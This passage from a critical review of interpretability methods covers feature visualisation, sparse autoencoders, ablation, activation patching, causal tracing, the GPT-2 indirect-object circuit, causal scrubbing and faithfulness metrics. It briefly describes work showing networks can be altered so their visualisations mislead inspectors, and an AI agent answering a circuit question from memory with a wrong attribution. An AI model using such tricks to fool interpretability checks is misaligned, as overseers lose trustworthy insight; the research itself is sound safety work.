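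*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows one way to test such a description. Pruning removes connections while preserving a neuron's responses to chosen images. For a neuron that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, one can prune once for each category and see whether different connections remain. As a control, the study split a mixture of both categories into random halves. The two halves produced overlapping circuits, which shows that the method does not produce separate circuits for just any two sets of images. The study also found that a neuron's responses to arcs at different rotations came from separable sets of weights, while its responses to arcs of different sizes shared weights. The *Distill* case for curves would have benefited from similar controls.

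The work was also laborious. The group expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and even at one month for every ten, a single researcher would need 83 years to study them all this way. In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage of the early layers, but the slides give no criterion for understanding a neuron. Most of the 3,000 can't have been studied nearly as closely as the curve family.

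According to *Curve Detectors*, the researchers understood the basics of curve neurons at first glance, and a visualisation together with dataset examples is already strong evidence of what a neuron does. If so, the months of further work mostly confirmed and refined what they could see in a few seconds. But their first impressions were right about neurons chosen because they were easy to understand. Testing how often this holds for neurons in general would have meant drawing neurons at random, writing down first impressions and then doing the full analysis, and *Curve Detectors* reports no such test.

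### Later checks of feature visualisation

The quick method depends heavily on visualisations, which other researchers soon tested on people. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Judy Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants reference images for a unit in a network and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Visualisations helped them choose, but ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit helped them more.

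In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested the claim that feature visualisations show what causes a unit to fire. Participants saw two versions of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to predict which would excite the unit more. If the claim is true, visualisations should be especially useful for this task, but they gave participants no clear advantage over photographs.

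Both experiments measure what people can learn from the images. A visualisation could correctly show what makes a neuron fire and still be too strange for most people to use, and *Curve Detectors* warned that reading one takes some skill. An expert might also do better with visualisations and dataset examples together than with either alone. Still, the results weaken the case for the quick method, because they suggest that adding the generated image to a set of photographs helps less than the *Distill* researchers supposed.

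Robert Geirhos and colleagues described a more basic problem in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They altered networks so that a unit's visualisation showed an arbitrary picture, while the unit behaved normally on ordinary photographs. This is possible because the optimisation passes through images unlike any photograph, which a network can process differently. The visualisation of an altered unit still shows something that makes it fire, so the argument from causation holds in a narrow sense, but the visualisation doesn't show what the unit does with real images. Nobody had tampered with InceptionV1's curve neurons, and their responses to photographs and drawings agree with their visualisations. Without such supporting evidence, a clear visualisation is weaker evidence of what a neuron does than it seemed in 2020.

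### The same form of argument for SAE features

Some mechanistic researchers continued to make several arguments for a single feature when they turned to language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to a small one-layer language model. For a few features, such as one for Arabic script, they tested whether the feature was active only on the relevant text, how much of that text it responded to, and whether it made appropriate continuations more likely. They also checked that no single neuron matched the feature and looked for a similar feature in a second model.

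Several of these arguments resemble those in the curve work. The check for a matching neuron is new, and it was needed because the case for using an SAE is weak if neurons already match its features. Labelling was also easier with text, because a computer can recognise Arabic characters and the researchers didn't have to label hundreds of examples by eye. Like the curve neurons, however, these features were chosen for close study because they seemed clear.

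Gorton's return to InceptionV1 used the original methods more directly. Gorton divided each feature's activations into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs from all of them, to avoid the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in BERT. Gorton also drew evidence from visualisations and the synthetic curves from *Curve Detectors*. A comparison of the available copy of InceptionV1 with the original revealed small differences in one type of layer that changed the model's behaviour significantly. If Gorton had not corrected them, the new features would have described a different network from the one the *Distill* group had studied.

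The SAE features also explained some neurons that the earlier researchers could not. The SAE broke down one second-layer neuron, which they had been unable to classify, into brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex edge filters. It split a double-curve neuron into two single-curve features and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that this third feature was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on activity. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the two single-curve features were stronger.

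This fits the suspicion, but the researcher chooses the penalty, and a stronger penalty doesn't necessarily bring the features closer to those the network uses. Gorton calls the paper a "very early report" and does not systematically defend its examples. The paper includes no control with a randomised network like the one Heap and colleagues ran the following year.

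## Causal interventions as the standard for circuits

Most of the arguments for curve detectors concern what makes a neuron fire. But a neuron can respond reliably to something and still have little effect on the network's output, as the "sentiment neuron" had shown. Researchers therefore began to test their claims about circuits by changing a network's activations while it ran and measuring how the output changed.

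### Signals that a network may not use

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how closely each unit of an image classifier was tied to a single class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest its average for all other classes. A unit that fires only for dogs scores 1, and one that fires equally for everything scores 0. They then ablated the units one at a time, setting each to zero, and recorded how much worse the network performed.

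Removing units one can test whether a network relies most on its selective units. In a network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports a similar result for ResNet-50, where removing class-selective units reduced accuracy less than removing random ones.

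Selective units may still matter despite this result. If several units detect dogs, the network may still recognize dogs without any one of them. Overall accuracy can also hide an effect. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study in which removing class-selective units made the network worse at some classes but better at others, so overall accuracy barely changed. Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity for whole classes and left open whether their result extends to simpler features such as curves. They did show that a unit's importance can't be inferred from its selectivity.

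Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked a similar question about probes. If a probe can read a property from BERT's activations, does BERT need that property to predict words? To find out, they removed it. Suppose a linear probe reads the property along a direction w. They subtract that direction from the activations h:

h′ = h − (wᵀh / wᵀw) · w.

Now wᵀh′ = 0, so this probe can no longer distinguish the labels. They train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they pass the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. Because any change to the activations might worsen BERT's predictions, they also run a control that removes the same number of random directions instead.

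| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | BERT intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
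| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

(The last three columns give BERT's accuracy at predicting words.)

A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information from BERT slightly improved its word predictions. Removing part-of-speech information, by contrast, made the predictions much worse than removing random directions did. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy didn't predict how much BERT depended on a property.

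The control also weakens Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that grammatical relations are among the properties that matter for word prediction. BERT's final layer has only 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 of them leaves only 30. Random removal lowered BERT's score by 82 points, nearly as much as the 87 points it lost when the information about grammatical relations was removed.

The finding about phrases came from an experiment in which BERT's input included the word it was predicting, which makes the task easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy by about one percentage point. Their method also removes only information that a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recovered a property removed from an earlier layer.

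### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Ablation removes everything a component contributes, which makes it hard to tell what information was lost. Activation patching instead replaces the component's activation with the one from a run on a slightly different input. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, any change in the output must come from information about that difference.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this to find out which parts of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, carry gender bias. They measured bias by the ratio

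y = P("he") / P("she")

for the next word. With one of their pairs of prompts, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on "The nurse said that". It gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y is 0.14.
2. Run it on "The man said that" and store the activations. Now "he" gets 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so y is 13.1.
3. Run it on the nurse prompt again, but overwrite one neuron's activation at the word "nurse" with the one stored for "man". Compute everything after that as usual.
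4. Compare the new y with 0.14.

If x is the nurse prompt, x′ the man prompt and z the neuron's activation, then

indirect effect = y(x, with z ← z(x′)) / y(x) − 1.

If the patched run gave a ratio of 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect would be 1. Changing the word itself has a total effect of 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. Vig and colleagues also changed the word while holding the neuron at its old value, which gives the direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through that neuron. These terms come from causal mediation analysis in statistics. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but also indirectly, by causing headaches that patients treat with aspirin. A medical researcher can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but anyone can run the same network on both prompts.

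Over 2,873 prompts, the total effect averaged 112 in the smallest standard version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in the same model with random weights, so the bias came from training. Vig and colleagues studied attention heads on other sentences, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Patching 10 of the model's 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and they concluded that the bias is concentrated in a few components. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the concentration, because many heads reduced the effect and the ten heads matched only the net effect of all 144.

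Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, patched in the opposite direction, from an intact run into a damaged one, to look for where a model recalls facts. They called this causal tracing. The model should continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They first stored the activations from a normal run. Then they added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one hidden state h, at a single layer and word:

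indirect effect = P("Seattle", with noise and h restored) − P("Seattle", with noise).

In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers, which process each word's position separately, contributed up to 6.6 points at that word, compared with up to 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject.

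Meng and colleagues tested this hypothesis by rewriting the weights of one such layer so that the model would, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test, 99.8% of their edits succeeded. But ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on where facts are stored, reached 99.6%, so this success is weak evidence for the hypothesis. They claim a clearer advantage on a harder dataset, where an edit also had to carry over to rephrased prompts and leave other facts unchanged.

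### What an intervention adds and what it takes for granted

A saliency map for the Seattle prompt could show that the model's answer depends on "Space Needle", which is unsurprising. Patching shows where inside the network information about the Space Needle affects the answer, and how much of the answer depends on it. Patching also makes a large change and measures the result, whereas a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Deleting pixels makes a large change too, but only at the input.

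The result of an intervention still depends on which prompts and units the researcher chooses. Patching finds only information that differs between the two prompts. "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" both call for a pronoun, so a component that makes a pronoun more likely could have the same activation in both runs. Patching it would then have no effect, even if the model couldn't produce a pronoun without it. Patching a single neuron will also show little if the information is spread over thousands.

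The choice of replacement values also matters. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the kind of noise Meng and colleagues used can push a model into states it never normally enters, or be too weak to have any effect where activations are large. Later studies found that conclusions about circuits can change with these choices, and that several different circuits can fit the same evidence.

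### The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for later circuit research with *Interpretability in the Wild*, a paper from Redwood Research. They tried to explain how GPT-2 small chooses the next word after one kind of prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It should choose "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule would be enough: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

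The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times (e^3.56) as probable as "John".

To find the circuit, they started at the output and worked backwards. The second prompt in each pair used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no right answer. Ordinary patching would have mixed together a head's direct effect and its effects through other heads. They therefore held all the other heads at their original activations, so that a change in one head could reach only a chosen destination. They call this path patching. They first looked for heads that act directly on the output, then for heads that act on those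 heads, and so on. They found 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
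| Name movers | 3 | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues also tested some of these descriptions separately. They calculated what a name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name, and that name was among its top five words more than 95% of the time. The figure for an average head was under 20%. They checked other roles less thoroughly and say they left out some tests of the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time.

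Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Ablation alone could have led a researcher to conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but they didn't test this.

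### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. All three use F(C), the average logit difference when only the circuit C works normally. To measure F(C), the researchers replaced the activation of every head outside C with its average over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a name occurs at a certain place but removes which name it is.

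**Faithfulness** compares the circuit with the full model M. The gap is

|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46,

so the circuit's own logit difference is 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10, and 3.10/3.56 is 87%. With the circuit alone, "Mary" is about 22 times as probable as "John", compared with 35 times for the full model. (One of the paper's appendix tables appears to give 2.62 for the same circuit, which would be 74%.) The criterion compares averages, so a circuit could score well even if it were much too confident on some sentences and not confident enough on others.

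**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the task. A circuit with one of them is perfectly faithful. But if the researcher removes that mechanism from both, the circuit fails and the model carries on.

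The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. They then searched for subsets with large gaps and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. One subset they found consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The subsets had no obvious meaning, so they didn't show what the circuit lacks. They write in the introduction that their circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

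**Minimality** requires every head v to matter in some situation. For each v there should be a set K of other heads in the circuit such that

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. One S-inhibition head, for example, makes a difference of 0.19, or 5% of 3.56, once the other three are gone. For two of the backup name movers the best figure is about 1%. This is a lenient test, because the researchers chose K separately for each head to bring out its effect.

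A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit from 13 of the heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the circuit they recommend. It did much worse on completeness than the recommended one when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but both circuits failed about equally badly under the targeted search.

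Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model identifies "John" by his being mentioned twice, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on duplication, though they concede that these examples could have been found without the circuit.

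The circuit also leaves out much of the model, including the feed-forward layers, which Wang and colleagues kept intact when they tested it. When they ablated all of these layers except the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% is therefore the performance of the circuit's 26 heads together with every feed-forward layer.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argued that most papers judged their explanations by ad hoc methods, and it proposed a stricter test. The researcher writes the explanation as a small diagram of steps and identifies the part of the network that carries out each step. Any such explanation implies that some activations can be swapped without changing the behaviour it explains, and the test swaps them to check.

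Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results and part C is irrelevant. It permits two kinds of replacement:

- **Equivalent activations.** In a run on (5, 6, 7), the activation of A can come from a run on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both.
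- **Irrelevant inputs.** C can receive any input at all. A can receive any second and third numbers, since it supposedly uses only the first.

The procedure starts at the output and works back to the input. At each step it picks a random replacement from all those the hypothesis allows, and it makes all the replacements in the same run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before. If B uses the third number, contrary to the hypothesis, performance should fall.

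Replacement activations always come from real runs on other inputs. Redwood Research argues that replacing activations with zeros or averages, including the averages that Wang and colleagues used, tests the wrong claim. Calling a component irrelevant to a task usually means that its activation carries no useful information about the particular input. Using the component's activation from another, randomly chosen input removes this information but keeps the range of values that later layers normally receive. Using an average also removes that variation.

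Redwood Research acknowledges gaps in the test. It checks only whether activations that should be equivalent can replace each other, which "is not strong enough to eliminate all incorrect hypotheses". A good score is also weak evidence for a vague hypothesis, because the more of the network a researcher calls important, the fewer replacements the test can make, and a hypothesis that rules out almost nothing will pass.

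### Interchange interventions

In 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a test that compares a network with an algorithm that the researcher believes it implements. The test makes changes that should alter the output in a predictable way, whereas causal scrubbing, a later method, mostly makes changes that should not affect the output.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes s, the sum of the first two. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the algorithm, s is 9 for the source. Putting this value into the run on the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. Now do the same in the network, copying the activations that supposedly represent s from the source run into the base run. If the network outputs 12, the intervention agrees with the hypothesis. If it still outputs 6, those activations don't play the role of s. The interchange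 intervention accuracy is

IIA = (interventions for which the network and the algorithm agree) / (all interventions).

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) shows how accuracy under interventions differs from ordinary accuracy. Its example is a tiny logical network that answers all four possible inputs correctly. Pairing every base input with every source input gives 16 combinations, and intervening on each of the algorithm's two intermediate variables makes 32 interventions. The network and the algorithm disagree on six of them, so the score is 26/32, or 81.25%. The network did not implement the algorithm until further training on such interventions raised the score to 100%, though its four answers were the same before and after.

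Researchers have to know which neurons to compare with each variable, though, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* names this as a clear limitation. If they choose the wrong neurons, they may miss a structure that is present. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) had the computer learn which directions in the activations correspond to each variable, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the approach to Alpaca, a much larger language model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, generalised the theory and offered it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

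A score below 100% is harder to interpret, because the algorithm might be right for most inputs and wrong for a few, or it might be a poor description that happens to predict many of the model's outputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) nevertheless uses the score as its measure of faithfulness. Wang and colleagues used a weaker definition of faithfulness, which requires only that the circuit perform as well as the model.

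### When search replaced hand analysis

By 2023 circuit analysis had become routine enough for Arthur Conmy, who had also worked on the GPT-2 circuit, and colleagues to automate part of it. The algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers and whose edges carry information between them. A person still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the level of detail. ACDC then starts at the output, moves backwards and tries to cut each edge by patching in the activation from a different prompt. It usually measures the damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities P and Q are identical:

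D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log(P(w)/Q(w)), summed over all possible next words w.

Let P be the full model's output, Q the output before the cut and Q′ the output after it. ACDC leaves the edge out if

D(P‖Q′) − D(P‖Q) < τ,

where the researcher sets the threshold τ. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC largely by whether it recovered circuits that people had found by hand, and reported that it recovered most of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, goes further by crediting it with rediscovering "complete circuits", including the one for indirect objects. But Wang and colleagues, who described that circuit, had shown that it wasn't complete. If ACDC returns an edge that they left out, ACDC may be wrong or they may have missed the edge, and comparing the two circuits can't show which.

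Automation also made a good faithfulness score weaker evidence of understanding. A team that spends months working out what each head does, and then finds that the circuit reproduces 87% of the behaviour, has tested its understanding to some extent. ACDC keeps whichever edges preserve the output, so its circuits should do well on that measure whether or not anyone understands them. Somebody still has to work out what the heads do and test those explanations. The circuits may also contain more edges than they need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which applies statistical tests to published circuits, found that two of them worked about as well without 20% of their edges.

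None of these tests became required. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal work in interpretability, finds that most studies still evaluate their explanations ad hoc. But the indirect object task became a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly so that its results can be compared with existing work on the task's circuit.

The circuit's familiarity is a problem when the researcher is a language model, because a model that has read about the circuit can name many of the right heads without running an experiment. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and lists its "canonical" heads, but credits them to a paper by Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

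## Re-analyses and theory that question causal evidence

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 recalls a fact, then edited the weights there, and the success of the edits seemed to confirm the location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and measured both the tracing effect and the success of an edit at several layers. If p is the probability of the new, false answer, success is

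(p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before),

which is 1 if the model becomes certain of the false answer.

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds it. At layer 6, where Meng and colleagues' method normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

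Tracing explained little of the variation in edit success partly because the edits worked almost everywhere. Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to the same noisy input that tracing uses, and even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

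"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that causal tracing shows where a model carries a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change can override it, but doesn't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. It also suggests that many layers could store a fact even if only some do. On that view, a successful edit isn't evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer, although many earlier studies had used edits as such evidence.

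### Backup components

Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 that take over when the name movers are removed, and suspected that dropout had produced them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

"The Hydra Effect" replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on another prompt, then measured how much each later layer added to the score of the model's preferred answer. In the paper's examples, one later attention layer began to contribute more, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the preferred answer's score lowered it less. Across 1,209 factual prompts, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score when the replaced layer was in the middle of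 the network. If such a layer adds 1.0 to the score for "baseball", replacing its output lowers the score by only about 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues give a toy model in which ablation misses the component completely. Let x be a component that copies the input u, and let the output be

y = x + f, where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

In the intact network, component x supplies the whole output y. Setting x to zero makes a backup component, f, supply it instead, so y stays the same and x looks useless. An automated method such as ACDC could discard a component like this. McGrath and colleagues point out that the compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation still gives some signal about a component's importance. They studied whole layers and one kind of prompt, and they offer only a conjecture about why a model would learn to compensate for damage that doesn't occur in normal use.

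### The settings of an intervention

Some researchers corrupt prompts for activation patching by adding noise to the subject, as Meng and colleagues did. Others replace the subject with a similar one, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tried both methods on the same tasks.

When noise was added to the subject, GPT-2 XL showed a clear peak in the feed-forward layers around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had reported. When the subject was replaced with another, the peak was hardly noticeable. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, depending on how many neighbouring layers were restored at once. Restoring three, five or ten layers together also produced a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time.

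Adding noise seems to do more than remove information. On the indirect object task, the name mover heads normally give "Mary" an average of 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the heads behaved as usual with the two names' roles reversed. When they added noise instead, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference after the swap, but only about half of it after the noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, replacing words gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

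The choice of metric also affects which heads patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda measured the effect of patching by the probability of the right name, they missed one of the two negative name movers, the heads that lower that name's score. The corrupted prompt had already reduced that probability to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that, and their threshold for detecting a harmful head was a fall of 0.027. The logit difference has no such floor, and they found both heads with it. They recommend using the logit difference and replacing words instead of adding noise. Researchers who do both still have to choose which words to replace. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while corrupting the two earlier names found all three with almost every technique.

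Zhang and Nanda studied how researchers find circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied how they score them. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then re-tested the circuit for indirect objects, for which Wang and colleagues had reported that 87% of the logit difference survives, and changed one choice at a time:

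- Removing connections between components, instead of whole components, gave substantially higher scores.
- Replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
- Removing components at every word, instead of only at the words where the circuit doesn't use them, also gave lower scores.
- Averaging over more prompts to compute the replacement values gave higher scores.

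Some combinations gave scores above 100%, which means the circuit gives "Mary" a larger advantage over "John" than the full model does. Others gave scores below 0%, which means it ranks "John" higher. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as connections at particular words. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well above 100%.

Even the order of the arithmetic changes the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Wang and colleagues' method averages the logit differences first, which gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 150%)/2, or 112.5%. The second method also gave much higher scores on the real prompts. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average hides how badly the circuit matches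 the model on some sentences.

Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a circuit made of connections should be tested by removing connections. Miller and colleagues argue that other choices define the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character. Replacing its activation with one from another string changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so this test leaves the connection out of the circuit. Setting the activation to zero destroys the position information, so the connection is included. Conmy and colleagues had used the circuit from the zeroing test as the correct answer while searching with a version of the replacement test, and their search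 algorithms appeared to fall short. Once Miller and colleagues matched the test to the answer, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, all three found the circuit perfectly.

So two faithfulness scores for the same circuit may both be correct but measure different things. A score of 87% is incomplete unless the paper also states what was removed and what replaced it.

### Patching along a single direction

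If a model represents a feature as a direction across many neurons, patching a whole component is too crude. Researchers can instead patch only along that direction. Let h_A and h_B be a component's activations on prompts A and B, and v a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

h_B′ = h_B + (vᵀh_A − vᵀh_B) · v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching activations along a direction can change the output in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their construction needs only a layer with two neurons. The first neuron is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later layer uses it. The second would change the answer if it were active, but it is 0 on both prompts. The layer's activations are therefore h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0).

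Copying the whole layer from A into B gives (1, 0). The second neuron is still 0, so the answer doesn't change. Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2:

h_B′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

With the second neuron on, the answer switches, just as it would if the researcher had found where the model stores the difference between the prompts. But that difference came from the first neuron, while the change in the answer came from the second, and the two are unrelated in normal operation.

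A search for the direction with the largest effect may well find one like this. This is especially likely in feed-forward layers, because many changes to their hidden activations cancel out before they reach the rest of the model. On the indirect object task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one such layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the layer contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit that Meng and colleagues used. An edit could therefore work by activating a normally dormant pathway, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing didn't find them.

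They don't reject the method. They found a direction in the residual stream for the same position information, and it held up under further tests. They could interpret this direction because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the surrounding circuit.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed the search method, argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations could qualify. They also argued that the examples found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The two-neuron layer shows why the definition is hard to settle. If the layer is measured along the two diagonals instead of the two neurons, it contains two directions that both carry the difference between the prompts and both affect the answer, but their effects cancel. Both descriptions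 are mathematically valid. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that real models contain such cancelling pairs in nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components, which is reasonable but unproven. Wu and colleagues may well have shown that the problem arises less often than Makelov and colleagues claimed, but an effect on the output still doesn't by itself show that the model normally uses the direction.

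### Two accounts of how networks multiply permutations

Two peer-reviewed papers on nearly the same small networks reached different conclusions. Researchers should be able to avoid most of these difficulties with networks that small, because they can examine every weight and every input.

The networks learn a group operation. One example is combining two rearrangements of five objects: given rearrangements a and b, the network must name the single rearrangement c that has the same result as doing b and then a. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued that networks solve this with representation theory, a branch of mathematics that assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. In their account, the network scores each candidate c by

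trace(ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c⁻¹)),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and c⁻¹ undoes c. For the right c, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Dashiell Stander and colleagues reverse engineered networks trained to combine rearrangements of five and six objects, and described a different algorithm. A coset here is a set of all the rearrangements that share some property, such as moving the fifth object to third place. If rearrangement b moves the fifth object to third place, and rearrangement a moves whatever is in third place to first, then doing b followed by a moves the fifth object to first place. Enough facts of this kind determine the combined rearrangement without any matrix multiplication.

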